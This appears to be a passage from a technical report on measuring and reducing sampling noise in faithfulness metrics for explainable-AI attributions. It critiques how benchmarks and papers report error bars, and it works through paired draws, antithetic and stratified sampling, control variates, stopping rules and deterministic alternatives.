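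The standard error and the bootstrap miss any error that comes from draws shared by all images.

In this example, the seed controls only the metric's random subsets. If it also controlled model training, "standard deviation over three seeds" would describe a different and probably larger quantity.

### What the larger benchmarks print

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics for images, 3D volumes and point clouds. It contains 378,000 scores, 50 for each of 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset. Klein and colleagues take the median score for each combination, average the medians over models and datasets, and rank the methods on each metric. They then report each method's mean rank and a standard deviation, $\hat\sigma$, which they use to judge how far to trust the mean.

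This $\hat\sigma$ measures disagreement between metrics, so it is not an error bar for a rerun. If a method ranks third on every metric, $\hat\sigma$ is zero, even if new draws would move it to fifth. The disagreement is still worth reporting, because for four of the methods, the metrics' ranks on images were significantly closer together than random ranks in only about 27% of cases.

Klein and colleagues also report p-values from a Mann–Whitney test on the ranks. The sample size for this test is the number of metrics, so adding images or draws does not increase it. LATEC has only three metrics for complexity. If the test compares three ranks with three others, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, so the result can't be significant at the usual 0.05 level even if one method is better on every metric.

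*BEExAI* (2024) compares explanation methods on 50 tabular datasets, using a package that offers eight methods and nine metrics. The package documentation's metrics page gives the number of draws for faithfulness correlation, but not for infidelity or max-sensitivity. It describes no uncertainty interval for any metric, so users who want one have to calculate it themselves.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) provides datasets, metrics, trained models and public leaderboards. Because everyone can explain the same trained models, differences in training need not affect a comparison. But a comparison on the same models can't show whether the ranking would hold if they were retrained.

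The datasets in OpenXAI have between 768 and 102,209 rows. If each test set were the same share of its dataset and scores varied equally between rows, the standard error over inputs would be about 11.5 times smaller on the largest dataset than on the smallest, while the standard deviation would be the same. A leaderboard that includes ± values therefore has to label them as standard errors or standard deviations.

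*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) reports the mean and standard deviation of ten trials. The main text doesn't specify what changes between trials, which could be the perturbations, the test points or the trained model. In one experiment, SHAP has an infidelity of 0.050 ± 0.023, and SHAPR, a version for correlated features, has 0.036 ± 0.013. These ranges describe the spread of single trials, and they overlap widely. If the trials are independent, the means have standard errors of 0.007 and 0.004, and the gap between them is 1.7 times its own standard error. The estimate of the gap could be more precise if both methods were tested on the same ten trials.

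Because SAEBench requires deterministic scores, repeating a run with the same seed doesn't show how much scores vary from run to run. Chanin's audit estimates this variation, but for only four autoencoders.

### A standard deviation over images

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four faithfulness metrics on a decision tree that predicts a number from an image of simple shapes. The tree's path for each image is visible, so they built an attribution from the pixels on that path and treated it as perfectly faithful. They report an average faithfulness correlation of 0.79 ± 0.30 over 2,000 images and state that the second number is the standard deviation of the individual images' scores.

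In 0.79 ± 0.30, the 0.30 is a standard deviation. Treating it as the margin of error for the mean would give a range of 0.49 to 1.09, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Dividing the standard deviations by $\sqrt{2000}$ gives the standard error of each mean.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation over images | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.787 | 0.296 | 0.007 |
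| Faithfulness estimate | 0.775 | 0.289 | 0.006 |
| Infidelity | 5.99 | 23.64 | 0.53 |
| Region perturbation | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.004 |

The average faithfulness correlation is 0.21 below the perfect score of 1, or about 32 standard errors. Noise can't explain a gap this large, so more draws or images wouldn't close it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are unreliable, but the attribution may also be partly responsible. They weighted each pixel by impurity, a measure of how well a split separates the training data, and this weight need not be proportional to the change in output when the pixel is replaced.

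They don't give the number of random subsets per image. If it was 100, as in the Quantus tutorial, the random draws would add a standard deviation of at most about 0.10 to each image's score under Fisher's approximation. They would account for no more than 12% of the variance behind the 0.30, so nearly all of the spread would come from differences between images. The mean would have a run-to-run standard error of about 0.002.

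Their second experiment used textured backgrounds. Infidelity had a mean of 86 million, a standard deviation of 11 billion and a maximum of 47.8 billion, which can't all be right. For non-negative values $x$ with a maximum of $M$, $x^2$ is never larger than $Mx$, so the standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{M \times \text{mean}}$, or about 2 billion here. A standard deviation of 1.1 billion would fit, so the likely cause is an error in the exponent.

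The image with the highest infidelity accounts for 28% of the mean. A symmetric ± describes such skewed scores poorly, and a median with a few percentiles would be more informative.

### Resampling by original input

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* tests how stable SHAP attributions are when network traffic records change slightly. It generates ten perturbed copies of each of 100 records, then keeps up to five per record for which the predicted class stays the same and the model's confidence changes by at most 0.05. For the random forest, this leaves 471 comparisons between a copy and its original, from 99 records. One score measures how much the five most important features overlap between the copy and the original.

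The 471 comparisons are not independent, because all copies of a record share one original attribution. If a record lies close to a point where the trees change their decision, most of its copies will probably get a different attribution.

Let $m$ be the number of comparisons per record and $\rho$ the correlation between two comparisons from the same record. Treating all comparisons as independent makes the interval too narrow by a factor of

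$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 471 comparisons from 99 records, $m$ is about 4.8. The factor is 1.3 if $\rho$ is 0.2, 1.7 if $\rho$ is 0.5, and 2.2 if all copies of a record give the same result. In the example with eight images, treating the 24 scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.09.

The study resamples the 99 per-record averages instead. The mean overlap is 0.885 for the random forest, with a 95% interval of 0.863 to 0.907. For XGBoost, another tree-based model, it is 0.783, with an interval of 0.763 to 0.804. These intervals cover variation from the choice of records, and also noise from the draws, because each record has its own perturbations. They don't cover variation from retraining or from changing the perturbation size. Halving the perturbation size raises the random forest's overlap to 0.912, above its interval.

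For each record, the study also reports a difference of exactly 0.0 between the stability scores from two stages of its analysis. This is evidence of deterministic reproducibility, as the study says, but exact agreement also implies that both stages used the same perturbations. The comparison therefore does not measure how much the scores would change with new perturbations.

### Standard deviations from a few seeds

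Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, explain the predictions of models that classify graphs, such as molecules. Their method uses a randomized search to find a small part of the graph that accounts for the prediction. The main results come from single runs. To estimate the noise, they reran the method with several seeds on 20 graphs from each dataset, and they warn that the resulting standard deviations are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

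The warning is justified. With three seeds and Gaussian noise, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. With five seeds, it extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times. The paper reports three seeds in the text but five in the table captions.

The number of seeds also affects the paper's comparisons. Verma and colleagues accept a difference from a rival method if it exceeds three times the two methods' combined standard deviation. If the true standard deviations were known, two equally good methods would differ by this much in 0.3% of comparisons. If both methods are equally noisy and each standard deviation is estimated from five seeds, the rate is 1.7%. With three seeds, it is 4%.

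A second mismatch makes it harder to tell which number is right. For the largest explanations on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the text gives standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.017 for two versions of the method, but the table gives 0.015 and 0.014. The text and the tables may describe different sets of runs.

In another respect, their comparisons are more cautious than necessary. The noise estimates are for an average over 20 graphs, but the main MUTAG results average over 148. If the search's errors are independent across graphs, the run-to-run standard deviation of the main results is about 2.7 times smaller than the estimate. This smaller figure still doesn't include variation from the choice of graphs or the training of the model.

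He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, report both a spread over seeds and bootstrap intervals, but for different models. They train a language model to describe the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Another language model then writes ten sentences from each description, and the main score is the percentage of those sentences that strongly activate the latent.

For Gemma-2-9B, four training runs of the system each used a new seed and a new sample of training latents, and all were tested on the same 100 latents. The scores were 41.8, 41.9, 40.7 and 39.8, with a standard deviation of 1.0. That standard deviation reflects the randomness of training but not the choice of test latents.

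For Llama-3.1-8B, one trained system was compared with descriptions written by GPT-5 by calculating the difference in score for each test latent. The average advantage was 5.9 points, and resampling the latents gave a 95% interval of 2.2 to 9.7. This interval accounts for the choice of latents but not for the randomness of training.

The two sources can be combined if training is about as noisy for Llama as for Gemma. The bootstrap interval implies a standard error of 1.9 points. Adding a training standard deviation of 1.0 gives a combined standard error of $\sqrt{1.9^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 2.1$, which widens the interval slightly, to between 1.7 and 10.1.

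A discrepancy in GPT-5's score matters more. The score is 52.5 in the bootstrap comparison but 54.47 in the main results, apparently for the same layer of the same model. With the higher score, the advantage falls to 3.9 points and the combined interval runs from −0.3 to 8.1, so the improvement is no longer clear. The two scores could come from separate runs of the evaluation. With ten independent sentences for each of 300 latents, the choice of sentences alone can give a score a standard error of up to 0.9 points, so two runs could easily differ by 2 points.

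### Choosing the settings or the seed

An interval describes the variation under one set of choices, so it does not show whether the evaluator tried several sets and published the most favourable one.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, studied how much the settings of a deletion score can change the result. They compared three explanation methods: the gradient, KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance backwards through the network. They varied the number of pixels removed per step, the replacement values and whether the attributions were normalised. The options they tested are all common in published work and give 18 combinations.

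On MNIST, LRP ranked last when the removed pixels were replaced with uniform noise and first when they were blurred instead. On PneumoniaMNIST, a dataset of chest X-rays, any of the three methods could rank first, depending on the replacement.

| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
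| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

A reader who saw only one row would have no reason to suspect a problem. Wickstrøm and colleagues report no error for these scores, so it is unclear whether KernelSHAP's lead of 0.40 in the last row would hold with new draws or different images. LRP's fall from first place to a distant last is much harder to attribute to noise.

They also searched for the settings that gave each method its best score, and some scores fell by more than two thirds. Part of this drop is probably a change of scale. In one MNIST comparison, all three scores fell to about 48% of their starting values. Removing twice as many pixels per step halves the number of steps, which would roughly halve an area calculated by adding up the steps. The changes in ranking are better evidence of manipulation, because all methods in a table row use the same settings.

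Evaluators can also change the ranking unintentionally by using different settings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight explanation methods on six model architectures and four datasets. The rankings often differed between settings but were very consistent across checkpoints from the same training run. Repeating an evaluation at several checkpoints can therefore make a ranking look more robust than it is.

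The choice of summary statistic can also change which model scores better. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* measures how much the sizes of the attributions change after a perturbation. The decision tree is more stable than the random forest by the median over all comparisons (0.037 against 0.045), but less stable by the mean over records (0.162 against 0.097). The study reports both summaries, which lets readers see the disagreement, and explains that they answer different questions.

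Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This leaves less room for selection, although the evaluator still decides which settings to include. It also takes much more computation. Lower scores are better, and averaged over four datasets, LRP scored 0.29 ± 0.14, KernelSHAP 0.31 ± 0.31 and the gradient 0.41 ± 0.30.

The benchmark's designers describe the number after the ± sign as a standard deviation and use it as evidence that rankings change between settings. But they report an average rank of 0.26 ± 0.00 for LRP on ImageNet. By their formula, a method's rank under one combination can only be 0, 0.33 or 0.67. A standard deviation of zero would mean the same rank every time, so the average would have to be one of those three values. Either the table contains an error or the ± sign has another meaning.

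Choosing a favourable seed has a smaller effect than choosing favourable settings, because run-to-run variation limits the gain. In the example with eight images, reporting the best of ten seeds would raise the score by only about 0.015 on average. This can still decide a close comparison. If two methods are equally good and equally noisy, one reported with the best of ten seeds will beat one reported with a single seed 91% of the time.

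Publishing the code doesn't reveal this kind of selection, because the chosen seed reproduces the published score exactly. Readers can only detect it by trying other seeds, or prevent it by insisting that evaluators fix their seeds in advance and report the results for all of them. He et al. report results for seeds 42, 43, 44 and 45 separately, which leaves less room for selection than a single score would.

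### The minimum a reader needs

To interpret a score, a reader needs at least six pieces of information:

- K, the number of draws per input, stated separately for each metric.
- N, the number of inputs, and how the evaluator chose them.
- The perturbation distribution, including the replacement values and the subset size or radius, together with settings such as normalisation.
- The number of seeds, what each one changes (the metric's draws, the attributions or the trained model), and whether the evaluator left any out.
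- The meaning of the ± sign: a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, and whether it is over inputs, seeds, metrics or settings.
- Whether inputs or explanation methods shared draws.

All of this fits in a table caption, which for the example could read: "The mean faithfulness correlation was 0.70, with a standard error of 0.09 over N = 8 randomly chosen test images. We used K = 100 random subsets of 224 pixels per image, replaced the pixels with black and applied no normalisation. We drew new subsets for each image but used the same ones for all explanation methods. Across three evaluation seeds, the mean had a standard deviation of 0.01, with the model, images and attributions fixed."

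## How can the noise be reduced?

Averaging a score over more draws always reduces its error, but halving the error takes four times as many draws. An evaluator can often get more precision from the same computation by choosing the draws more carefully or by comparing methods on the same draws. Fixing the seed, the most common precaution, doesn't reduce the error.

### Fixed seeds

In the toy model, a seed that gives an infidelity of 0.33 gives 0.33 on every rerun. The target is 2, so anyone who reruns the code gets the same inaccurate number.

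A fixed seed is useful for debugging, because any change in the score must then come from the code, the model or the data. Wang calls it a "brittle" way to remove noise from language-model tests, since it only works on exactly the same model. In explanation metrics too, if a developer retrains the model slightly, the same perturbations will produce different errors, and the change in the score will mix the effect of retraining with noise.

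Two methods scored with the same seed don't necessarily get the same perturbations. LIME uses random numbers to build its attribution and a plain gradient doesn't, so if the metric draws from the same generator, it will start at a different point in the sequence for each method. To make the draws match, the evaluator can save the perturbations and reuse them, or give the metric its own generator with the same seed for each method.

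### Scoring all methods on the same draws

Suppose methods A and B get the same K perturbations. Let the value of a single draw have standard deviation $\sigma$ for both methods, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between A's value and B's value on the same draw. The variance of the difference on one draw is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of the average difference is

$$\text{Var}(\bar A - \bar B) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{K}.$$

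With $\sigma = 0.3$ and K = 100, separate draws ($\rho = 0$) give a standard error of 0.042 for the difference between A and B. Shared draws with $\rho = 0.9$ reduce it to 0.013, which would otherwise take 1,000 draws per method. The individual scores are as noisy as before, so their error bars don't show the improvement. The evaluator has to subtract the scores draw by draw (or input by input) and then calculate the standard error of the differences.

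The correlation is high when both methods make similar errors on the same perturbations. This is likely for the 1,536 LIME settings of Iselborn and colleagues, whose squared errors consist almost entirely of the same change in the model's output. The correlation can be low or even negative when the methods make their large errors on different perturbations. For example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the toy input the attribution (1.5, 1, 0.5), which has an infidelity of 1. This attribution has no error when all three features are removed, where the gradient makes its largest error. The correlation between the two methods' squared errors is −0.63, so sharing the draws increases the standard error of the difference by 15%.

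As Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *The Method of Common Random Numbers* explains, sharing is certain to be safe if both values rise, or both fall, as the underlying random number increases. Squared errors usually don't meet this condition. The correlation can also be low in other situations:

- Each explanation method adds its own random errors, as LIME does.
- The deletion score uses random replacement values, but the methods remove features in different orders.
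- The attributions jump at different points in the neighbourhood used for max-sensitivity.

Even so, sharing draws is still the better choice for infidelity if running the model takes most of the computation. Scoring two methods on K separate draws each takes 2K model runs in total. With the same 2K runs, the evaluator could score both methods on 2K shared draws, and the variance of the difference would never be higher than with separate draws. In the toy model, it is a third lower despite the negative correlation. This doesn't apply to max-sensitivity, where every method has to compute its own new explanations.

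The draws should be shared across methods but not across inputs, because errors common to all inputs don't average out as inputs are added.

Most of the evidence for paired comparison comes from other fields. Wang gives the example of two language models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the analysis treats their scores as independent, the gap must reach 11 percentage points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Benchmarks of explanations nearly always use the same inputs for all methods, so their designers could calculate paired standard errors without new model runs.

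### Antithetic draws

Statisticians have long had other ways to reduce noise. *Variance Reduction Methods* dates stratified sampling to Neyman's work in 1934, antithetic draws to 1956 and the systematic treatment of control variates to 1964. None of the three appears to have been tested on a quality score for explanations, so this report tries them on the toy model below to see what effect they might have.

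Antithetic sampling pairs each random draw with its mirror image. For Gaussian noise, this means using each perturbation $I$ together with $-I$. If the two resulting values each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $r$, their average has variance $\sigma^2(1+r)/2$. When $r$ is negative, this is lower than the variance from two independent draws. *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to image generators, which turn random noise into pictures. Opposite noise produced strongly negatively correlated images, and confidence intervals for some image statistics became up to 90% narrower.

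For infidelity, antithetic draws would often do harm. Jia and colleagues prove that full cancellation requires the values at $I$ and $-I$ to sum to a constant. But if the model is roughly linear around the input, reversing the perturbation flips the sign of the prediction gap, and squaring removes that sign. Suppose the model is $f(x) = 2x$ and the attribution is 1. A perturbation of 0.5 gives a gap of −0.5, and a perturbation of −0.5 gives a gap of 0.5. Both squared errors are 0.25, so the second model run adds no information.

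Antithetic draws are more promising for a deletion score with random replacement values. The evaluator replaces a feature with $u$ in one run and with $1-u$ in the next. In the toy model, every output falls when a replacement value falls, and the correlation between the two AOPC values is −0.94. The average of an antithetic pair has a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.35 for the average of two independent runs. Image models respond to single pixels much less regularly, so the gain for them would probably be smaller.

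For scores based on feature subsets, the mirror image of a subset is its complement. Faithfulness correlation fixes the subset size, so the complement can be used only if each subset contains exactly half the features.

### Stratified draws

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the possible perturbations into groups and takes a set number of draws from each. According to Mascagni's *General Principles of Monte Carlo*, this reduces the variance if values differ more between groups than within them.

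The number of removed features is a natural grouping in the toy model. Removing one feature always gives a squared error of 0, removing two gives 0, 1 or 4, and removing all three gives 9. With seven independent draws, the standard error of the infidelity is 1.20. With three draws from the first group, three from the second and one from the third, it is 0.42. (With only seven possible perturbations, it would of course be better to test each of them once.)

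The same idea could help when a few important perturbations are rare. With random square patches, the evaluator could divide the image into a grid and draw the same number of patches from each cell, so that no region is missed. The Quantus tutorial's 100 random subsets of 224 pixels leave about 64% of a 224-by-224 image untested. Shuffling all 50,176 pixels and splitting them into 224 subsets would instead test every pixel exactly once.

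Such subsets are no longer independent, so Fisher's formula for the error of a correlation doesn't apply to them. *Variance Reduction Techniques*, a textbook chapter, notes that methods for reducing the error often make it harder to estimate. A simple solution is to repeat the whole shuffle several times and estimate the error from the spread of the results.

### Control variates

A control variate is a second quantity that the evaluator computes on the same draws and whose true average is known. If the draws happen to overestimate this average, they have probably misjudged the score too, and the evaluator can correct for it. With $Y$ as the value of interest and $X$ as the control, the corrected estimate is

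$$\bar Y - b\left(\bar X - E[X]\right), \qquad b = \frac{\text{Cov}(X,Y)}{\text{Var}(X)}.$$

Its variance is $1-\rho^2$ times the original variance, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. The gain drops quickly as the correlation weakens. A correlation of 0.95 has the same effect as taking about ten times as many draws, 0.90 about five times as many, and 0.70 only about twice as many.

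For infidelity, one possible control is the predicted drop, because its average can be calculated from the attribution and the perturbation distribution without running the model. In the toy model, the predicted drop averages 3.43 and has a correlation of 0.85 with the squared error, so using it as a control reduces noise as much as taking 3.6 times as many draws. The correction changes the results of the two three-draw runs from 0.33 and 4.33 to 1.06 and 3.37, both closer to the target of 2. These figures assume the ideal $b$ of 1.69. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate $b$ from the draws, which adds a small bias.

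In *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) tested this technique on attributions, but not on the attributions' quality scores. They approximated the model with a linear or quadratic function whose Shapley values can be calculated directly, and used the same feature subsets for the model and the approximation. They estimated the Shapley values of 40 inputs 50 times each, on five datasets. The table gives the reduction in variance for the most important features, across all their sampling methods.

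| Model | Simulated data | Four real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10% to 59% | 3% to 94% |
| Neural network | 9% to 58% | −1% to 92% |
| Random forest | 31% to 56% | 1% to 24% |

The results for random forests are weak because a forest's output changes in steps. A smooth approximation follows these steps poorly, so the correlation is low.

These results matter for quality scores because noise in an attribution increases its expected infidelity. If a control variate removed 80% of the variance from every attribution, and the errors of different features were independent, it would also remove 80% of that increase, but the noise from the metric's own random sampling would remain.

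### Stopping at a target width

The number of draws needed depends on $\sigma$, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, review rules that use the draws themselves to decide when to stop. A simple two-stage version works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable margin of error $h$ for the score, or for the difference between two methods.
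2. Make a pilot run of perhaps 100 draws and calculate their standard deviation $s$.
3. Set $K = (1.96\,s/h)^2$ and round up.
4. Make K new draws, and calculate the score and its 95% interval from these alone.

With $s = 0.3$ and $h = 0.02$, K is 865. The usual interval formula applies to the final draws because the evaluator fixes K before making them.

Wu and Kawai warn that sampling often ends too early when an evaluator skips the pilot and instead recalculates the interval after every draw, stopping as soon as it is narrow enough. This happens because the interval is narrowest when the first few values happen to be close together. In the toy model, an evaluator who starts checking after three draws has a 19% chance of seeing three zeros and stopping with a perfect score and an interval of zero width. A pilot run can fail in the same way if the important perturbations are rare.

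Wu and Kawai also describe rules that stop sampling when another draw barely changes the average. These rules control the size of that change, which can be much smaller than the error in the average. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the 101st draw typically moves the average by about 0.003, while the standard error is still 0.03.

Checking repeatedly is even riskier if the evaluator stops as soon as the difference between two methods looks significant. An example is checking a 95% interval after each of several equal batches of draws when the methods are equally good.

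| Number of checks | Chance of declaring a false winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With no limit on the number of checks, the evaluator would be certain to declare a winner eventually. An ordinary interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance, and *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls peeking at the data to choose the size a form of "p-hacking". A confidence sequence avoids this problem by using a series of wider intervals. With 95% probability, all of them contain the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any time and for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) constructs such sequences for many kinds of data. For Gaussian values with a known variance, the intervals in one standard type of sequence are at best about 1.5 times as wide as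 an ordinary interval, so the same precision takes about 2.4 times as many draws.

These stopping rules also come from general statistics, and evaluations of explanations don't seem to use them. For a benchmark that runs overnight without supervision, the two-stage procedure is probably enough.

### Directed Prediction Change

Iselborn and colleagues propose a metric that uses no random draws. Directed Prediction Change (DPC) is a variant of the deletion score for attributions that describe how the output responds to small changes in the input, such as the gradient. An ordinary deletion score can penalise these attributions even when they are correct. Suppose the model is $f(x) = 2x$, the input is −1 and the replacement value is 0. The gradient is correctly given as 2, but replacing the feature raises the output from −2 to 0. An attribution does well on a deletion score when removing important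 features lowers the output, so this one counts as a failure.

DPC corrects the sign at each step. If step $t$ replaces feature $i$ with the value $b_i$, then

$$\text{DPC}_t = \text{sign}(\phi_i)\,\text{sign}(x_i - b_i)\left[f\big(x^{(t)}\big) - f\big(x^{(t-1)}\big)\right].$$

In the example, the signs are positive and negative, so the change of +2 becomes −2 and counts as a success. (The published formula has the sign of the replaced feature's new value in place of $\text{sign}(x_i - b_i)$. Since the replacement value is zero, this would make every score zero. The accompanying text refers to the direction of the perturbation, as in the version above.)

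The evaluator replaces the features in 20 steps, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. The score is the area between the two curves, with more weight on early steps, and a higher score is better. This takes 40 model evaluations per input, compared with 640 for infidelity in the same study. On the skin-lesion images, the average running time fell from 4,925 to 594 seconds, a factor of 8.3.

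The size of the speedup depends on whether infidelity needs 640 draws. If its running time is proportional to the number of draws, infidelity with 77 draws would be as fast as DPC. The relative error for one image would then be about 16% under the Gaussian approximation, which is a good reason to prefer a deterministic score. For an average over 3,072 images with separate draws, the error would be about 0.3%, so DPC has much less of an advantage for comparing methods on a whole dataset.

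Iselborn and colleagues checked whether DPC and infidelity rank explanations similarly. Low infidelity and high DPC are both good, so a negative rank correlation means agreement. They analysed LIME separately because it had far more settings than the other methods.

| Data and model | All methods except LIME | LIME settings only |
|---|---|---|
| Credit data, linear model | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Credit data, neural network | −0.42 | +0.70 |
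| Skin lesions, linear model | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin lesions, InceptionV1 | −0.42 | −0.64 |

The rankings by infidelity and DPC agree moderately, but for LIME on the credit network they are mostly opposite. Iselborn and colleagues suspect this is because many settings have almost the same infidelity, and because the heavily regularised ones, with attributions close to zero, are outliers. These nearly empty explanations rank last on infidelity, but their DPC scores are near zero, which is better than the negative scores of some other settings. The researchers prefer DPC's ranking because users can easily recognise an empty explanation as useless, but may believe a wrong one that looks plausible.

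The first cause can't explain the reversal by itself. If infidelity scores are almost identical, noise can scramble their order, but this pulls a correlation towards zero, not to +0.70. The outliers could explain the reversal if they make up a large share of the 729 settings, and recalculating the correlation without them would have tested this. If the outliers don't explain it, the two metrics probably measure different things on this model.

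### What a deterministic score gives up

Infidelity averages over perturbations in many directions, whereas DPC follows one path through the features in each order. Rerunning DPC gives exactly the same score, but a different replacement value or number of steps could change it. DPC therefore replaces sampling error, which the evaluator could have measured and reduced, with dependence on design choices that a standard error over draws would not capture.

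Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness metric by which comparisons it makes, how it assesses each one, and how it combines the results. Switching from infidelity to DPC changes all three. Infidelity uses random noise, assesses each comparison by squared error, and averages the results, whereas DPC uses an ordered sequence of replacements, assesses each by signed change, and combines the results into a weighted area. DPC is therefore not a more precise estimate of infidelity, even where the two metrics agree.

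Because the attribution determines the path, DPC tests each explanation method on different perturbed inputs, whereas infidelity can test them all on the same ones. When each step replaces a single feature, as on the credit data, DPC depends only on the order and signs of the attributions. For example, the attributions (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) would get the same DPC, although their infidelities could differ greatly.

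For images, each step replaces thousands of pixels, and DPC uses the sign of their summed attributions and summed changes. Iselborn and colleagues acknowledge that pixels with opposite directions can cancel out in these sums, which makes the metric less accurate. They suggest studying how the number of steps affects the score. Until then, an evaluator could report DPC for a few different step counts and replacement values, just as they would report several seeds for a metric that isn't deterministic.

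### Averaging attributions over noisy inputs

Some metrics reward noise in an attribution. The parameter-randomisation test replaces a model's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the attributions before and after. An explanation that depends on the model should change a lot, so low similarity counts as good. But Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noise in the attribution can also lower the similarity, which makes noisy methods look more faithful than they are.

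The gradient of a deep network fluctuates sharply between nearly identical inputs. Repeating the test on the same input would not reveal this noise, because the gradient is the same on every run.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose a smoothed version. It adds Gaussian noise to the input K times, averages the K attributions for the original model and for the randomised one, and then compares the averages:

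$$\text{similarity}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Phi(x+\eta_k),\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Phi_{\text{random}}(x+\eta_k)\right),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the noise added to copy $k$.

A simple calculation shows why averaging helps. Let each attribution consist of a stable part with variance $S$ and independent noise with variance $V$. If similarity is a correlation and the stable parts have correlation $c$, the measured correlation is

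$$c\,\frac{S}{S + V/K}.$$

With $S = V$ and $c = 0.4$, the result is 0.20 without averaging and 0.39 with 50 copies. Averaging therefore removes most of a noisy method's undeserved advantage.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried the smoothed test on photographs with seven explanation methods. Gradient-based methods scored worse than before, as the noise argument predicts, while some others barely changed. The largest gap in similarity between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 for the VGG-16 network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. The scores changed little beyond 50 copies, so the researchers recommend K = 50, although small variations remained at 300 copies.

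They then used MetaQuantus to compare the reliability of the two tests. The smoothed test scored higher in 12 of 16 settings, but on average by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation over three repetitions reached 0.12 in some settings, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

Smoothing requires 50 times as many explanations and adds random draws to a test in which only the weights were random. Hedström, Weber and colleagues also point out that noisiness is arguably a property of the explanation method. As with averaged LIME runs, the smoothed score may therefore measure an explanation that no user receives.

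They also propose an alternative that needs less computation, with no noisy copies and only two explanations per input. It measures how much the complexity of an attribution increases after all the weights are randomised. This version also beat the original test in 12 of the 16 settings, with an average improvement of 0.035 across all 16.
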